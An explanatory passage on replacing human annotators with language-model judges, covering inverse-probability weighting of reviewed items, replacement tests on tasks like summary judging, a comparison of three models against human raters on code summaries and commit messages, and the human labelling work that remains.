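The reviewed items are not a random sample, so putting them straight into the correction formula would bias the estimate. Each difference has to be divided by the item's chance of being reviewed, so an item with a 10% chance counts ten times. This works only if every item has some chance of review, so it fails with a strict cut-off, which gives some items no chance.

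### Which tasks have models taken over?

Lambert reports that models now write most of the example answers that chatbots learn from. They also do much of the routine scoring of outputs, and Mei and colleagues found that human evaluation of long texts is becoming less common. The 2026 replacement tests suggest that this change is justified for tasks such as judging summaries or detecting abuse of chatbots, provided the developer wants the panel's shared view.

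In the same tests, no model could replace an annotator in judging persuasion or labelling the hate-speech corpus. A study by He and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with held-out human raters on code summaries, code readability and the messages programmers write to describe their changes. Over the full datasets, all three models agreed significantly less well with the panel than a human rater did on every criterion. The researchers reused prompts written for older models, so better prompts or newer models may narrow the gap. But on whether a message explains the reason for a change, the humans scored 0.78 and the models between 0.60 and 0.64, a large gap for better prompts to close.

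People still do work that these tests don't cover. Professionals write the rubrics that judges apply, and in September 2026 OpenAI's contractors were still rating ChatGPT's replies. People from a particular group remain the best source for the range of opinion within it. Developers also need human labels to test whether a model can replace human annotators. About 100 items with three labels each are often enough for this test, but developers have to repeat it after changing the model, the prompt or the kind of comments the model labels.
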